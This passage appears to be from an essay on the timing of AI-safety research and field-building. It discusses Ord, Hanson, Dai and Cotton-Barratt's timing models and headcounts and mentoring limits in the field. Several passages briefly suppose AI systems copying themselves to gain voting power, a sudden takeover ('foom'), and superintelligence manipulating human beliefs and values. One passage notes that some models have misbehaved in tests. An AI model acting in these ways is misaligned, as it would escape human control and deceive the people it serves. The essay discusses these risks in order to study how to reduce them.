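| Population ethics | Mostly no | No | Not yet | A little | Theory can wait |
| Moral status of AI systems | For laws, yes | Yes | Possibly | For laws, yes | Theory can wait, rules cannot |
| Treaty on space resources | Perhaps | Yes | Yes | Uncertain | Broad rules cannot wait, shares can |
| Drug discovery | No | For trials, yes | No | For a short time | Search can wait |
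| Division of researchers | Yes | Yes | Partly | If the options differ | Cannot wait |

Population ethics compares outcomes in which different numbers of people exist. One of its problems is whether adding a happy person makes the world better. The answer will matter greatly if people come to decide how many minds to create across many star systems, but the arguments will still be available then. It already affects present choices to some extent, since a person who gives no weight to people who might never exist has less reason to prevent extinction. For now, a funder can average across theories. If preventing extinction is worth 10 units on one theory and 2 on another, and the funder finds them equally plausible, it is worth 6 on average. This is only a working rule, because philosophers disagree about whether values from different theories can be measured on the same scale, but it would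 let the funder act before the dispute is settled.

An AI system has moral status if its interests matter for its own sake. Caviola (2026), in *Open strategic questions for digital minds*, thinks that the question of which systems have it cannot be resolved in the short term and that leaving it to superintelligence is partly right. But laws and norms cannot wait that long, because some American states have already considered bills that would ban legal personhood for AI and declare AI systems non-conscious. Legislators could also make the opposite mistake and give AI systems too much power. MacAskill and Moorhouse point out that a rule of one vote for each copy of an AI system would give most power to whichever system copied itself fastest. Whether a law grants or denies rights to AI systems, making it provisional, with a date for review, would be safer than making it permanent.

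Another difficulty in leaving this question to AI is that companies may train their systems to deny that they are sentient, whatever the truth is, so the later answer could depend on earlier training choices. *What would adults in the room know about AI risk* also calls for separating questions that AI can answer well from those that humans ought to answer themselves. Moral status may be a question for humans, since the AI system has a stake in the answer.

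How useful early work is also depends on timelines. Caviola notes that legal infrastructure typically takes years or decades to develop, so if advanced AI is close, work on the technical design of AI systems becomes more important than legal work. He also thinks early welfare work plausibly matters most if AI ends up only partly aligned or if many groups share power, since a fully aligned and benevolent system could manage without it and a fully misaligned one would ignore it.

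The main reason for a treaty on space resources is that the first country to exploit them could turn a temporary lead in technology into a permanent one. Earth receives only a tiny fraction of the Sun's output, so a country with industry in space could outgrow all its rivals without attacking them. Other star systems might also be easy for their settlers to defend, which would make the first allocation last. A broad rule against exclusive claims is therefore worth pursuing while countries are still unsure who will lead. Vaintrob would leave detailed plans for dividing galaxies until after the early period, which is compatible with seeking the broad rule now. The weak point is that the major powers might not agree, in which case the treaty would fail the last part of the test.

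Different tasks within a field may need different timing. In drug discovery, the search for candidate drugs can wait, because AI would soon find far more of them than chemists could. But MacAskill and Moorhouse expect AI to speed up drug development less than mathematics, because drug development requires slow and expensive experiments. If AI produces a thousand promising candidates and hospitals can test only 50 a year, the tests will take 20 years. Building more capacity for trials and shortening approval procedures could therefore be worth starting early.

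The question of how to divide researchers between safety and other risks passes the test most clearly. Directors and funders act on some answer every year, and the people they train will find it hard to change fields. They can correct a bad division later, but they cannot recover the years already spent on it. Only the last condition is in doubt, and meeting it depends on finding options that are available and different enough to matter.

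### Why urgency is not enough

A sceptic can accept these results and still want every available researcher to work on alignment. A question that cannot wait may still matter less than safety research, or the people who could work on it now may be unable to make progress. Autonomous weapons are an urgent subject, but a safety engineer who switched to working on them this year would have been very unlikely to change Russia's vote.

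Urgency does help people decide the order of their work. Suppose a researcher has two years, and an urgent question is worth 6 units, but only if someone answers it in the first year. If the only alternative is a single safety project worth 10 units in either year, the researcher should answer the question first and then do the project, for a total of 16. If there is enough safety work to produce 10 units each year, doing only safety work gives 20. The sceptic is right in the second case, which is the more likely one when safety researchers are scarce and have more good projects than they can finish.

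Research on digital minds already competes with AI safety for people. According to the digital minds newsletter *The Vatican, AI legal personhood, and Claude's constitution*, MATS and SPAR, both best known for training AI safety researchers, now run fellowships or mentoring programmes on digital sentience. When a place goes to someone who would otherwise have studied alignment, alignment research loses that person's work, and the loss matters even if the questions about digital minds are urgent.

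The sceptic has to judge safety projects by the same standard, though. If Vaintrob is right, some work on aligning superintelligence is also better left until later. A researcher who spends a year on an urgent question worth 6 units of good, instead of on deferrable alignment work worth 1, does 5 units more good.

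## Whether safety research is worth more early or late

In *The timing of labour aimed at reducing existential risk* (2014), Ord gave nearly the opposite of the advice to make AI safe first and settle priorities afterwards. He thought most research on specific dangers, including AI, should come late. For the next decade, he thought, people who wanted to reduce existential risk should put more of their effort into choosing the right problems and building up the skills, money and people that the later research would need.

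### Five effects of timing

Ord's reason for delay is nearsightedness. Distant problems are harder to see, so people who work on them early are more likely to misdirect their effort. He imagines a researcher who spends ten years trying to make self-improving AI safer. She might then discover that AI was not the greatest danger, that she had worked on the wrong part of the problem, that mainstream AI researchers would have done the same work anyway, or that regulation mattered more. She did nothing foolish, but she would have achieved more by waiting until she could see the problem better.

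The other four effects favour early work. Course setting, or deciding what a field's people should work on, is worth more early because a correction then applies to more years of work. Ord's example is a movement that trains specialists in one danger when it should train people who could work on several.

The benefits of self-improvement also build up over the remaining years. Ord counts skills, time management and political influence as self-improvement, as long as they last and take little effort to maintain. Suppose a researcher spends a year on training that raises their output by 10%. If they have 30 working years left before the danger arrives, they gain three years of output. If they have five, they gain half a year, which is less than the training took. For an organisation, becoming less likely to collapse is a particularly important improvement.

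Growth means using labour now to have more labour later. Money in a bank or the stock market might buy twice as much labour after two or three decades. Recruitment can produce far more, because some recruits bring in others. Ord thought that an hour spent recruiting early could well lead to a hundred hours of later work. A gain that large requires a long period of growth. A field growing at 17% a year becomes about 110 times as large in 30 years but only about five times as large in ten. Growth also slows once the people easiest to interest have joined. Recruiting too fast could lower the quality of a movement's thinking, change its values or make it more likely to fall apart.

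Ord's skyscraper illustrates serial depth. If a solution needs four discoveries, each of which takes five years and builds on the one before, it will take 20 years however many people join in the last five. Ord was least certain about this effect. The business examples he knew of spanned a couple of years at most, and starting early raises the risk of working on the wrong problem.

### How large the effects might be

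Ord thought it quite plausible that specific research done in 2014 was worth less than a tenth of the same research done later, while work on growth or course setting could produce ten times as much value. These were rough judgements, but a simple calculation shows how early research could lose so much value. Suppose any of the four mistakes in his example would make the research worthless, and each independently has a 50% chance of happening when AI is decades away and a 10% chance when it is close. On average, early research then keeps 0.5⁴, or about 6%, of its value, and late research keeps 0.9⁴, or about 66%.

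Nearsightedness matters much less for money, influence and committed supporters, because people can redirect them when the problem becomes clearer. Ord therefore expected the best career advice to change over the decades, from movement building and course setting, to collecting flexible resources, and finally to specialist technical work.

He made exceptions for early research that helps the field itself. This research might give the subject enough academic standing to attract mainstream researchers, and a movement that stayed abstract for too long would struggle to keep its donors and members. In July 2014, one reader of *The timing of labour aimed at reducing existential risk* went further, commenting that a group that only talks about doing research will attract people who like to talk about research. The reader also thought that concrete work teaches things that planning cannot, and that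 the movement might disband before the later period came.

The plan depends on how far away the danger is. Ord relied on a survey of 174 experts by the Future of Humanity Institute (FHI), then a research centre at the University of Oxford. The median expert gave a 50% chance of roughly human-level AI by 2040, or by 2050 among those in a list of the top 100 AI researchers. He took this to mean that most of the risk from AI was 25 to 35 years away. But an expert who gives a 50% chance by 2040 also gives some chance to 2025 or 2030, and a movement that had spent its first decade mainly on recruitment would have had little research ready by then.

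In January 2026 Toby Tremlett, who curates posts on the Effective Altruism Forum, featured the Global Priorities Project essay again and asked whether the past decade's effort had been well allocated. His poll asked whether more of it should have gone into community growth and less into research. One commenter thought that the movement still lacked the talent and power needed to solve big problems, and had several times drained people and money from projects that were producing growth. Another wanted it to learn from the School for Moral Ambition, which had persuaded Harvard students to consider meaningful careers over highly paid ones. A third thought short AI timelines less likely than the people who dominate the discussion do, and said that this largely determined the answer. All three leaned towards growth, but three comments are weak evidence about how a decade's effort should have been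 divided, and the third depends on a forecast that can't yet be checked.

### Keeping only a few people on watch

Ord wanted to postpone specific research but start building the field. The economist Robin Hanson thought it was too early even for that. In AI Impacts' *Conversation with Robin Hanson*, an interview from September 2019, he compared it to asking people in the year 1000 to found a field for preventing nuclear war. He argued that work on a field should not start much earlier than needed to have it ready in time, and he expected human-level AI to be at least a century away. He also worried that years of public warnings would teach people to dismiss the danger before it became acute.

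People who wait will know more when they act, and the money they save in the meantime can earn a return. Hanson accepted that a danger which arrives without warning could outweigh both advantages. The usual example is "foom", a scenario in which a single AI system suddenly becomes powerful enough to take over the world. If foom has a 1-in-200 chance of happening each year, the chance over the next ten years is about 5%, which is high enough that someone should prepare for it.

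Hanson thought foom unlikely because most innovation consists of many small steps. The best locomotives, for example, had improved fairly smoothly since about 1800. If AI needs 200 years of steady progress and is halfway there, the chance that it arrives in the next five years is far below the 2.5% that a constant yearly chance of 1 in 200 would give.

He had argued the same point in February 2019 with the independent writer Wei Dai, in the comments under Dai's *Some disjunctive reasons for urgency on AI risk*. Hanson agreed that a few people should work on any problem that will eventually need attention, so somebody can tell the others when the problem is close. But he saw people calling for much more. Researchers in most fields say their own field needs more money, and he thought everyone else should demand better evidence than their word.

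Dai's post listed reasons for urgency that don't depend on foom. AI systems might become so much more capable than people that property rights no longer protected anyone. Alignment might be such a competitive disadvantage that aligned systems could never catch up with misaligned ones already in use. Control of the economy might pass to AI slowly by machine standards, but too fast for people to solve alignment in time. Superintelligent systems might also change what people believe and value, through propaganda or clever philosophy, without taking their property. These dangers justify an early start, though, only if the time between the first clear signs and the loss of control is too short to do the work.

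Dai gave a reason to start early. The safest approaches to alignment seemed to require solving hard philosophical problems, which might take a century or more, so starting with a clear ten-year warning would be "pretty hopeless". If the philosophy took 60 years and AI arrived in 2100, people who began in 2019 would finish in 2079, but people who waited for a ten-year warning would begin in 2090 and finish in 2150. Hanson doubted that solving such problems would be of much use. He expected the useful work to start once people could see what the relevant systems looked like and try out variations on them. Dai replied that philosophy could complement that work.

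They also disagreed about what waiting saves. Hanson argued that people could exchange resources today for more resources later. Dai pointed out that this works for money but not for researchers, because keeping a researcher out of alignment this year doesn't create more researchers later. Since the field was already shorter of talent than of funding, Dai expected saved money to do little good later. Hanson answered that there was nothing to debate if no resources could be moved from one use to another. Dai seems right about researchers. They can produce more researchers by teaching, but that is Ord's growth effect, and it requires them to start early.

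### Can a late rush make up for lost time?

Hanson held that solving problems depends mostly on the total resources devoted to them, and much less on time. Several readers of *Some disjunctive reasons for urgency on AI risk* disagreed. One wrote that 50 mediocre physicists could not have replaced Einstein, and that 50 Einsteins would not have found general relativity 50 times as fast. Another guessed that a software project's output is proportional to the time multiplied by the logarithm of the number of programmers. By that formula, ten programmers produce five times as much in ten years as 100 programmers do in one year, although both teams put in 100 programmer-years.

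A late rush would work better if alignment needed a single breakthrough that a small group could make. Ten independent teams would then have nearly ten times one team's chance of success, as long as each team's chance was small. Epoch AI's *Parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* states more generally that extra researchers speed up progress only if they can divide the research into different useful tasks, work on them at the same time and combine the results. Two teams that write the same paper achieve little more than one would. Nobody knows which of these patterns alignment will follow, and different parts of it may follow different ones.

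A funder who expects a warning might still benefit from spending early. *The optimal timing of spending on AGI safety work* (2022) models a funder who divides money each year between research, influence over AI developers, and savings. The funder aims to maximise the chance that AGI (artificial general intelligence, roughly AI with human-level abilities across the board) goes well. A warning that let the funder spend 10% of the money in the last six months improved the outcome by 36%. But the best plan with a warning also included more spending in the years before it.

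The modellers had not expected this, and they speculated that a warning works like extra money. In the model, the chance of success rises slowly with preparation, then steeply, then slowly again. A funder with enough money to reach the steep part has good reason to keep spending until it does. Using their best guesses for the inputs, the modellers found that the funder should spend between 5% and 35% of its capital a year. They estimated that actual spending was at most 3%. Other inputs would give other answers, but the result shows that expecting a warning is not by itself a reason to save until it comes. Savings can also disappear. The post named the FTX Foundation as one of the field's main funders, and the cryptocurrency exchange behind it went bankrupt in November 2022.

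### What AI progress has done to each side

Hanson restated his view in *Why Not Wait On AI Risk?* (June 2022), arguing that people have usually learned to control systems by seeing in detail how they do concrete tasks. If an AI scheduler at a taxi firm stopped sending cars to waiting passengers, he wrote, the firm would soon notice and replace it. He added that recent machine-learning systems were improving gradually and that none seemed remotely inclined to mount a coup.

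Progress since then has weakened his forecast more than his rule for when to start. In 2019 he called it "crazy extreme" to give human labour a 15% chance of becoming obsolete within ten years and a 35% chance within 20. Those periods have not ended, but nobody can now plausibly compare AI safety to nuclear policy in the year 1000. Even so, expectations about when AGI will arrive have moved back and forth. Wiblin (2026), in *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2026?*, recalls that he was finishing an explanation of why people had come to expect AGI later when the mood reversed.

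Hanson's rule was to wait for concrete systems, and to build a field only when the time left roughly matches the time needed to build it. AI companies now release systems that researchers can study directly, and some have already misbehaved in tests. Someone who accepted all his reasons for waiting in 2019 should therefore support a substantial effort now, unless they think dangerous AI is still very far off or will look nothing like today's models.

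His emphasis on concrete designs has held up better. Nobody could have run Anthropic's audit of Mythos 5.2 in 2014, because no such model existed. This also fits Ord's point about nearsightedness. But people need years of training before they can run such studies, so this doesn't mean the field should have waited for the models before recruiting.

Faster progress also weakens Dai's argument from philosophy. If the philosophy takes 60 years and AI arrives in 2035, work begun in 2019 will finish 44 years too late. An early start helps only if AI arrives after 2079, so the argument is strongest under the long timelines that Hanson preferred. Dai had already suggested looking for approaches to alignment that would be just as safe without the philosophy. If AI is close, that search is more likely than the philosophy to finish in time, unless AI can greatly speed up the philosophy.

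Ord's advice is also out of date, and would be even if his forecast had stayed the same. He recommended putting more effort into growth and course setting for about a decade, and that decade ended in 2024. If most of the risk from AI still lay between 2039 and 2049, people would now have 13 to 23 years left. A field growing at 17% a year grows less than eightfold in 13 years, compared with more than a hundredfold in 30. By Ord's own reasoning, the balance should by now have shifted somewhat towards direct work.

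### Why unlikely early dates can deserve extra work

A second commenter on Ord's essay pointed out in July 2014 that its plan neglected the possibility that AI arrives early. Suppose that AI might come in ten years or in 50, and that most safety research will happen more than 20 years from now. A researcher who starts today will then contribute a larger share of the total if AI comes in ten years than if it comes in 50. In *Allocating risk mitigation across time*, Cotton-Barratt (2015) developed this idea into two models that compare an extra unit of work aimed at early arrival with one aimed at late arrival.

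Both models depend on how the chance of success rises with effort. The derivation is in the Global Priorities Project's *How to treat problems of unknown difficulty*. Assume that a problem has a fixed difficulty D, and that people solve it once they have put in D units of work but not before. Nobody knows D, even to the nearest power of ten. The simplest way to represent this ignorance is to spread the probability evenly over the powers of ten between a lowest plausible difficulty x and a highest y. The chance of success by the time total effort reaches z is then

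log(z/x) / log(y/x).

A problem might need anything from 10 to 100,000 researcher-years, a range of four powers of ten. If the amount needed is equally likely to fall in each of the four, every tenfold increase in effort adds 25 percentage points to the chance of success, and every doubling adds about 7.5. Going from 1,000 researcher-years to 2,000 raises the chance from 50% to 57.5%. Going from 10,000 to 20,000 raises it from 75% to 82.5%, the same gain for ten times as much extra work.

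The value of one more researcher-year is the slope of this curve:

1 / (z × ln(y/x)).

At a total of 1,000 researcher-years, one more researcher-year adds about 0.011 percentage points. At 10,000 it adds a tenth of that, because marginal value is inversely proportional to total effort. Total effort here means all the work people will have done by the time they need the solution, including work they have not started.

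The approximation is worse when people know more about the difficulty. If the job includes a routine part that will certainly take 1,000 units, the first few hundred units cannot finish the job. If a slow but sure method takes 100,000 units, much of the probability should be at that figure. If the problem may be impossible, its value has to be multiplied by the chance that it can be solved. Cotton-Barratt also proposed a "law of logarithmic returns" for whole research fields, which contain many different problems.

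### The direct model

Cotton-Barratt uses S for the problem of making AI safe if roughly human-level AI arrives within 20 years, counting from 2015. L is the same problem if such AI arrives 20 to 70 years away. He leaves out later dates because current work is likely to matter less for them. With X standing for either S or L:

- v(X) is the expected value of an extra unit of work on X now.
- p(X) is the probability that people will face X.
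- m(X) is the chance that the extra unit solves X.
- n(X) is how relevant work done now will be to X, compared with work done when AI has nearly arrived. This represents nearsightedness.
- r(X) is all the relevant work that X will have received by the time AI arrives, supposing that X is the problem people face.

An extra unit is valuable only if people face the problem and the unit solves it, so v(X) = p(X) × m(X). Logarithmic returns make m(X) proportional to n(X)/r(X). Dividing the value for S by the value for L gives

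v(S)/v(L) = p(S)/p(L) × n(S)/n(L) × r(L)/r(S).

The last ratio has L on top because an extra unit achieves less on a problem that will get more work anyway. Cotton-Barratt collected estimates of the ratios from researchers at FHI. The table also includes h(X), the work people had already done on X by 2015, which the growth model uses.

| Ratio | What it compares | Number of estimates | Range | Median |
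|---|---|---|---|---|
| p(S)/p(L) | Probability of early and late arrival | 8 | 0.17 to 1.7 | 0.22 |
| n(S)/n(L) | Relevance of present work | 5 | 0.5 to 3 | 1.5 |
| r(L)/r(S) | Total work by the time AI arrives | 5 | 1.4 to 30 | 10 |
| h(L)/h(S) | Work already done | 5 | 1 to 10 | 3 |

With the median estimates, v(S)/v(L) = 0.22 × 1.5 × 10 = 3.3, so an extra unit of work on early arrival was worth about three times as much as one on late arrival. The researchers thought late arrival was about four and a half times as likely, but they also expected it to receive ten times as much work, because there would be more time and a richer world to pay for it.

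If the other two medians are right, early work is more valuable whenever more than about three times as much work would be done if AI arrived late as if it arrived early, since 0.22 × 1.5 × 3 is roughly 1. One of the five researchers put that ratio at only 1.4, which would make late work more valuable. The product of the three ratios ranges from 0.12, using the lowest estimate of each, to 153, using the highest. As far as the published figures show, no one gave all the lowest or all the highest estimates, but Cotton-Barratt warned that switching from one person's estimates to another's could reverse the conclusion.

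### The growth model

The direct model assumes that work done today has no effect on how much work other people do later. Cotton-Barratt doubted this, so he built a second model with the opposite assumption, that the work on each problem grows exponentially because earlier work attracts more. In that model, if somebody increases the total by 1% now, the total when AI arrives will also be 1% higher than it would have been.

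With logarithmic returns, a 1% increase adds the same amount to the chance of success whether the total is 1,000 researcher-years or 100,000. The arrival date and the eventual total therefore drop out. What matters is how large an extra unit is compared with the work already done, which is 1/h(X). The formula becomes

v(S)/v(L) = p(S)/p(L) × h(L)/h(S).

With the medians, this is 0.22 × 3 = 0.66, so work on late arrival is now worth about one and a half times as much as work on early arrival.

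The models disagree because they make different assumptions about how an extra unit of work affects the later total. Suppose people have done 100 researcher-years of work on each problem, and the totals will reach 1,000 for early arrival and 10,000 for late arrival. In the direct model, one more researcher-year adds only one researcher-year to the final total. That is a thousandth of the early total but a ten-thousandth of the late total, so it is worth ten times as much if AI comes early. In the growth model, the extra researcher-year leads to more work and grows at the same rate as the field. It becomes 10 researcher-years by the early date or 100 by the late date, which is 1% of the total in both cases, so the tenfold advantage of early work disappears. With the medians, early work keeps only the advantage of starting from a smaller base, which doesn't make up for the lower probability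 of early arrival.

Cotton-Barratt meant the models to err in opposite directions, and expected the truth to lie between them. Assuming endless exponential growth is unrealistic and makes late work look better than it is. He concluded that neither kind of work was worth hundreds of times as much as the other, so an unusually good project on one would often beat a typical project on the other. He also weakly favoured more work on early arrival.

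Work for early and late arrival should also differ in type. People preparing for AI to arrive early may have to guess what kind of AI they will face and solve that case, because they have no time for a more general solution. Work for late arrival is useful mainly because it attracts attention and further work, so people should plan it to do that.

Cotton-Barratt suspected that researchers would avoid early scenarios for a bad reason, the risk of looking foolish. If someone rightly gives early arrival a 1% chance and spends 20 years preparing for it, people will probably say afterwards that the chance was close to zero all along. But a large group working on early arrival could give the impression that they are sure of it. If AI then did not arrive early, the public might take less interest in the later risk.

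### The same models with a higher chance of early arrival

The 2015 researchers' median estimate made late arrival far more likely than early arrival. To illustrate shorter timelines, suppose instead that the two are equally likely, so that p(S)/p(L) = 1. This value is an assumption, chosen to show how much the answer depends on the ratio. Ord argues in *Broad Timelines* that the evidence is not enough to determine the date precisely. With the other medians unchanged, the direct model gives 1 × 1.5 × 10 = 15 and the growth model gives 1 × 3 = 3, so work on early arrival is now worth more than work on late arrival in both models.

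The other inputs have also changed since 2015. Researchers can now study systems that may resemble the ones they are worried about, which makes present work more relevant to early arrival. But far more people are now preparing for early arrival, so the gap in total work may be smaller than tenfold. If n(S)/n(L) has risen to 3 and r(L)/r(S) has fallen to 4, the direct model gives 1 × 3 × 4 = 12, which is close to 15.

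The growth model's result is less robust. In 2015 the median researcher thought that three times as much work had gone into late arrival as into early arrival. That ratio may have reversed, because much of today's research examines current models and is most useful if AI arrives soon. If twice as much work has gone into early arrival as into late arrival, h(L)/h(S) is 0.5, and the growth model also gives 0.5. Work on late arrival would then be worth twice as much, even though early and late arrival are equally likely. The choice between 12 and 0.5 depends on how much further work an hour of research or recruitment still leads to before AI arrives.

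## How a research field grows, and how long it takes

An hour spent recruiting leads to more research only if the recruit learns to do the work before AI arrives and stays in the field. Training programmes publish a fair amount about the first year of this process but much less about the later years, when a junior researcher learns to choose good problems and then to train other people.

### From newcomer to mentor

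People often know about AI safety long before they work on it. Asya Bergal, who works for the grantmaker Coefficient Giving, collected several career histories for *The case for AI safety capacity-building work* (2026). Marius Hobbhahn received a copy of Bostrom's *Superintelligence* in his first week at university in 2015. He studied computer science and machine learning to prepare for safety work, began research on the side in 2022, and then founded Apollo Research, which tests AI systems for deception. Ryan Kidd became interested around 2020, during a physics doctorate, and by late 2022 he was helping to run MATS, a research fellowship that he now heads. A commenter on Bergal's post said that in many cases people do useful work within a year of getting involved. Bergal chose people who had succeeded, so the histories show how fast the process can be rather than how long it usually takes.

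Three programmes publish figures on the early stages. BlueDot Impact runs introductory courses online, ARENA teaches machine-learning skills in London, and MATS pairs fellows with experienced researchers who supervise them on a project.

| Programme | Length | What participants get | What happens next |
|---|---|---|---|
| BlueDot course | 25 to 40 hours | Free teaching | 25% find "impactful roles" within six months |
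| ARENA, May to June 2026 | 5 weeks, full-time | Teaching, food and housing | 26 of 27 finished, and 6 had safety jobs to go to |
| MATS, summer 2026 | 12 weeks, plus 6 months or more for some | $15,000, housing, meals and a $12,000 computing budget | About 80% of past fellows work in AI safety |

BlueDot reports that 25% of its graduates find an impactful role within six months, which means that three in four do not. The figure is hard to interpret. Laura Thomas-Walters, a specialist in evaluating programmes, points out in *Do AI safety talent programmes work?* (2026) that BlueDot doesn't define an impactful role or say how many graduates the percentage covers.

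ARENA lost only one participant, but people who have moved to London for five weeks have good reason to finish. The organisers of TARA, a part-time course, asked each participant for a bond of 150 Australian dollars to discourage dropouts, according to *Widening AI Safety's talent pipeline*. ARENA's participants estimated that they would have needed 9.6 weeks on average to learn the same material alone, so the course saved them about a month. One thought they might never have got round to it alone. The six people with jobs had all accepted them before the course began. Another six were applying for jobs, and two of those applications came about through the course.

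A MATS fellowship is more expensive, at $40,800 for each additional fellow, according to what MATS told donors. If 80% stay in the field, each one who stays costs $51,000, not counting mentors' unpaid time. For *Where do AI Safety Fellows go?*, Christopher Clay looked up 647 current and former fellows of nine programmes and found that about 80% were still working in AI safety. He considers this figure rough, because he covered only people who mention their fellowship on LinkedIn and judged quickly who counted. About 11% had gone on to another fellowship, so for them this stage lasted longer than three months.

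New researchers usually get their first job some time before their first important result. Kidd says the most valuable things MATS fellows produce, such as new organisations and influential research, typically take another 6 to 18 months. In a MATS survey from the third quarter of 2025, 17 of the 20 respondents from three older cohorts had published something since their fellowship, compared with 12 of the 33 from the two newest cohorts. Successful alumni were probably more likely to answer, but that affects both groups alike, and the difference between them is about what one would expect if papers take a year or two.

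Learning to work independently takes longer. Employers told John Teichman, who wrote MATS's *AI Safety Talent Needs in 2026*, that a three-month project is often too short to show whether someone can do research without close supervision. The traditional way to learn this is a doctorate. Kidd's took from 2017 to 2023, and one of the same length started in autumn 2026 would end in 2032. Kidd doesn't think safety researchers need a doctorate, and people who already have one can skip most of the wait. Twelve of ARENA's 26 participants had a doctorate or were working on one.

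Other jobs have delays too. Engineers who build safety measures into an AI company's products need skills that usually take years in industry to acquire, so companies tend to fill these jobs with existing staff. In policy, Teichman's interviewees wanted people who had worked in government, because much of what policy staff need to know about how officials make decisions isn't written down.

Nobody seems to have measured how long it takes before a researcher can train others. Liza Tennant, who took an earlier ARENA course, returned in 2026 as a guest speaker from Google DeepMind. But giving a talk is much easier than supervising someone's research for a year.

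Waiting between programmes can take as long as the training. A software engineer who took BlueDot's course in January 2026 and got into every programme at the first attempt would apply to ARENA by early March and attend from 25 May to 26 June. She would then apply by the September deadline for MATS's winter fellowship, which runs from 19 January to 10 April 2027. With a six-month extension, she would finish in October 2027, 21 months after she started, having spent about ten of those months in full-time training.

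### Counting the field

The most detailed headcount is Stephen McAleese's *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025*, which estimated that AI safety had about 1,100 full-time equivalents (two half-time workers count as one), up from about 400 in his 2022 estimate. The field therefore grew by about 40% a year, a rate at which it doubles in about two years.

Technical research grew more slowly than the rest. It went from 300 to 600, or 26% a year, while policy, governance and advocacy went from 100 to 500, or 71% a year. One of McAleese's readers estimated that the number of people making AI more capable was growing by 30% to 40% a year. If so, technical safety research may be falling behind the work on making AI more capable.

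McAleese listed 67 active technical organisations and 49 non-technical ones. For each, he looked at the staff page, LinkedIn and published work, then made what he called an intuitive guess at its number of safety staff. He also fitted curves to the whole period from 2010 to 2025, which show slower growth of 21% a year for technical staff and about 30% for non-technical staff. For these curves, he assumed that every organisation has always had as many safety staff as it has now. Google DeepMind, for example, appears with 30 safety researchers in 2010, the year it was founded. This assumption inflates the early numbers and so makes growth look slower than it was.

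The 40% figure may be too high. McAleese's 2025 list includes organisations that he left out in 2022, so some of the apparent growth comes from better counting. If the true total in 2022 was 550, the field grew by only 26% a year.

Both totals are probably too low. McAleese counted people at organisations that work on AI safety, so he missed many academics who do similar research under another name. In a comment on his earlier estimate, he said he suspected that safety research in academia had grown faster than the organisations he tracked. A reader noticed that McAleese had raised his figures for past years, and inferred that the true number of technical researchers in 2025 might be 50% to 100% higher, which would make it 900 to 1,200.

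Safety staff at the AI companies are hard to count too. McAleese lists about 105 people at Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI combined. According to Mentat's *Safety's rounding error*, the columnist Parmy Olson estimated in *Anthropic, OpenAI Talk Safety. Headcounts Don't* (2026) that roughly 373 of the more than 11,000 staff at those three companies and xAI work full-time on safety. Using her figure for the companies would raise McAleese's total to nearly 1,400, though the two may define safety work differently.

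Nobody appears to have repeated McAleese's count in 2026. Kidd puts the field at 2,000 to 4,000 full-time equivalents. Growth from McAleese's 1,100 to that range would be 82% to 264% in about a year, which is hard to believe, so Kidd is almost certainly counting more kinds of work. The evidence supports growth of around 25% to 40% a year among specialist organisations, but there is little evidence about the rest of the field.

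### The limit on mentors

Introductory courses have grown much faster than the field. BlueDot trained 400 people in 2022 and 3,500 in 2024. An online course can expand by adding discussion groups, but later training needs experienced researchers as mentors. MATS, for example, had 100 mentors for the 120 fellows in its summer 2026 programme.

Kidd says that producing a researcher is slow because many people drop out, much of the knowledge passes only through something like an apprenticeship, and few people can mentor. He also says that strong mentors seem to be much rarer than strong fellows. MATS doesn't pay its mentors, and the best will supervise only people they have chosen, so it can't expand just by assigning more fellows to each mentor.

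Teichman heard much the same from the 23 hiring managers, research leads and funders he interviewed in the last quarter of 2025. They told him a senior researcher can supervise only a few juniors before supervision suffers, even when there is money to hire more. Organisations therefore prefer people who need little supervision and rely heavily on recommendations from colleagues they trust. This makes it harder for newcomers to get the experience that would let them work unsupervised.

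The sample is small, and MATS chose the organisations. Teichman describes the result as a synthesis of impressions, and he did fewer interviews about governance than about technical work. MATS also has an interest in the conclusion, since it raises money to train people. Some interviewees said that internal headcount rules prevented a few larger organisations from hiring even though their staff could have taken on more people, so more mentors wouldn't help there.

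Mentoring limits how fast a field can grow. Suppose a field has 1,000 people, 200 of whom can mentor. If each mentor takes two trainees a year and half of the trainees stay, the field gains 200 people a year, or 20%, before subtracting anyone who leaves. It still gains 200 if twice as many people want to join. To grow by 40%, the field would need either four trainees per mentor or 400 mentors. Taking four trainees would reduce the attention each one gets, and adding 200 mentors would take years.

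Fast growth also makes experienced people a smaller part of the field. If a field grows by a fraction g each year and nobody leaves, the share of people with at least four years' experience in it is 1/(1 + g)⁴. That share is 48% at 20% growth, 26% at 40% growth, and 6% if the field doubles every year. Recruits who have done research elsewhere need less help, which reduces the problem. But a field can't keep doubling every year if it takes four years to produce a mentor and each mentor can take only a few trainees.

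Dilution can be hard to see from inside a programme. A fellowship that tests applicants' programming might find that each intake scores higher than the last, even as fewer fellows have thought about how AI could become dangerous. Whether the fellows are getting better depends on what the field needs, because recruiting more people who can carry out experiments will not by itself produce more people who can decide which experiments to do.

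Organizations can raise the limit. MATS has moved from two fellowships a year to three. GovAI, which studies AI governance, had a record 74 people in its three-month fellowships in 2025 and ran them in Washington as well as London. Some of Teichman's interviewees suggested four-week trials, which would let them assess four or five times as many candidates. A trial helps an employer find someone who is nearly ready, but it doesn't train candidates who aren't.

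Kidd argues in *AI safety undervalues founders* that the field gives too little status to people who start organisations, and that a shortage of them limits how fast it can grow. He admits that he has less evidence than he would like and that, as a founder, he has a conflict of interest. A new organisation can create jobs without waiting for an existing one to expand, and about 10% of MATS alumni have founded an organisation or team. But a founder who hires senior researchers from elsewhere in the field moves mentors around without adding any. The field gains when the founder manages people well or gets more out of the same mentors' time.

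### Would these people have joined anyway?

Bergal argues that capacity-building can multiply a researcher's contribution. A researcher who quickly persuades an equally talented friend to spend a career on AI safety gives the field almost twice as much work as the researcher would have done alone. She believes that many recent recruits to organisations such as Apollo, METR and Anthropic's safety teams could found or help run capacity-building projects, and would do more good that way. Buck Shlegeris, who runs the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, told her he didn't know how many of them could do this, but that those who could should seriously consider it.

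The multiplier works only if persuasion changes what people do. Bergal's main evidence is a survey her team ran in 2023 of 329 people who worked on global catastrophic risks or seemed likely to. The team asked them to name the four most important influences on their careers, without giving them a list to choose from. 60% named at least one programme or organisation that the team funded. University groups were named most often, by 25%, followed by 80,000 Hours' career advice, by 20%.

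This is good evidence that people remember these programmes as important, but weaker evidence that the programmes made them join. Bergal warns that her team found some respondents through capacity-building organisations, and that people may have thought of programmes funded by Coefficient Giving because Coefficient Giving was asking. The answers also mostly reflect events between 2020 and 2022. The survey could not show how many people had joined a university group and then gone into another career. A group that influenced 80 future researchers would have a success rate of 40% if it had 200 members, but 0.4% if it had 20,000.

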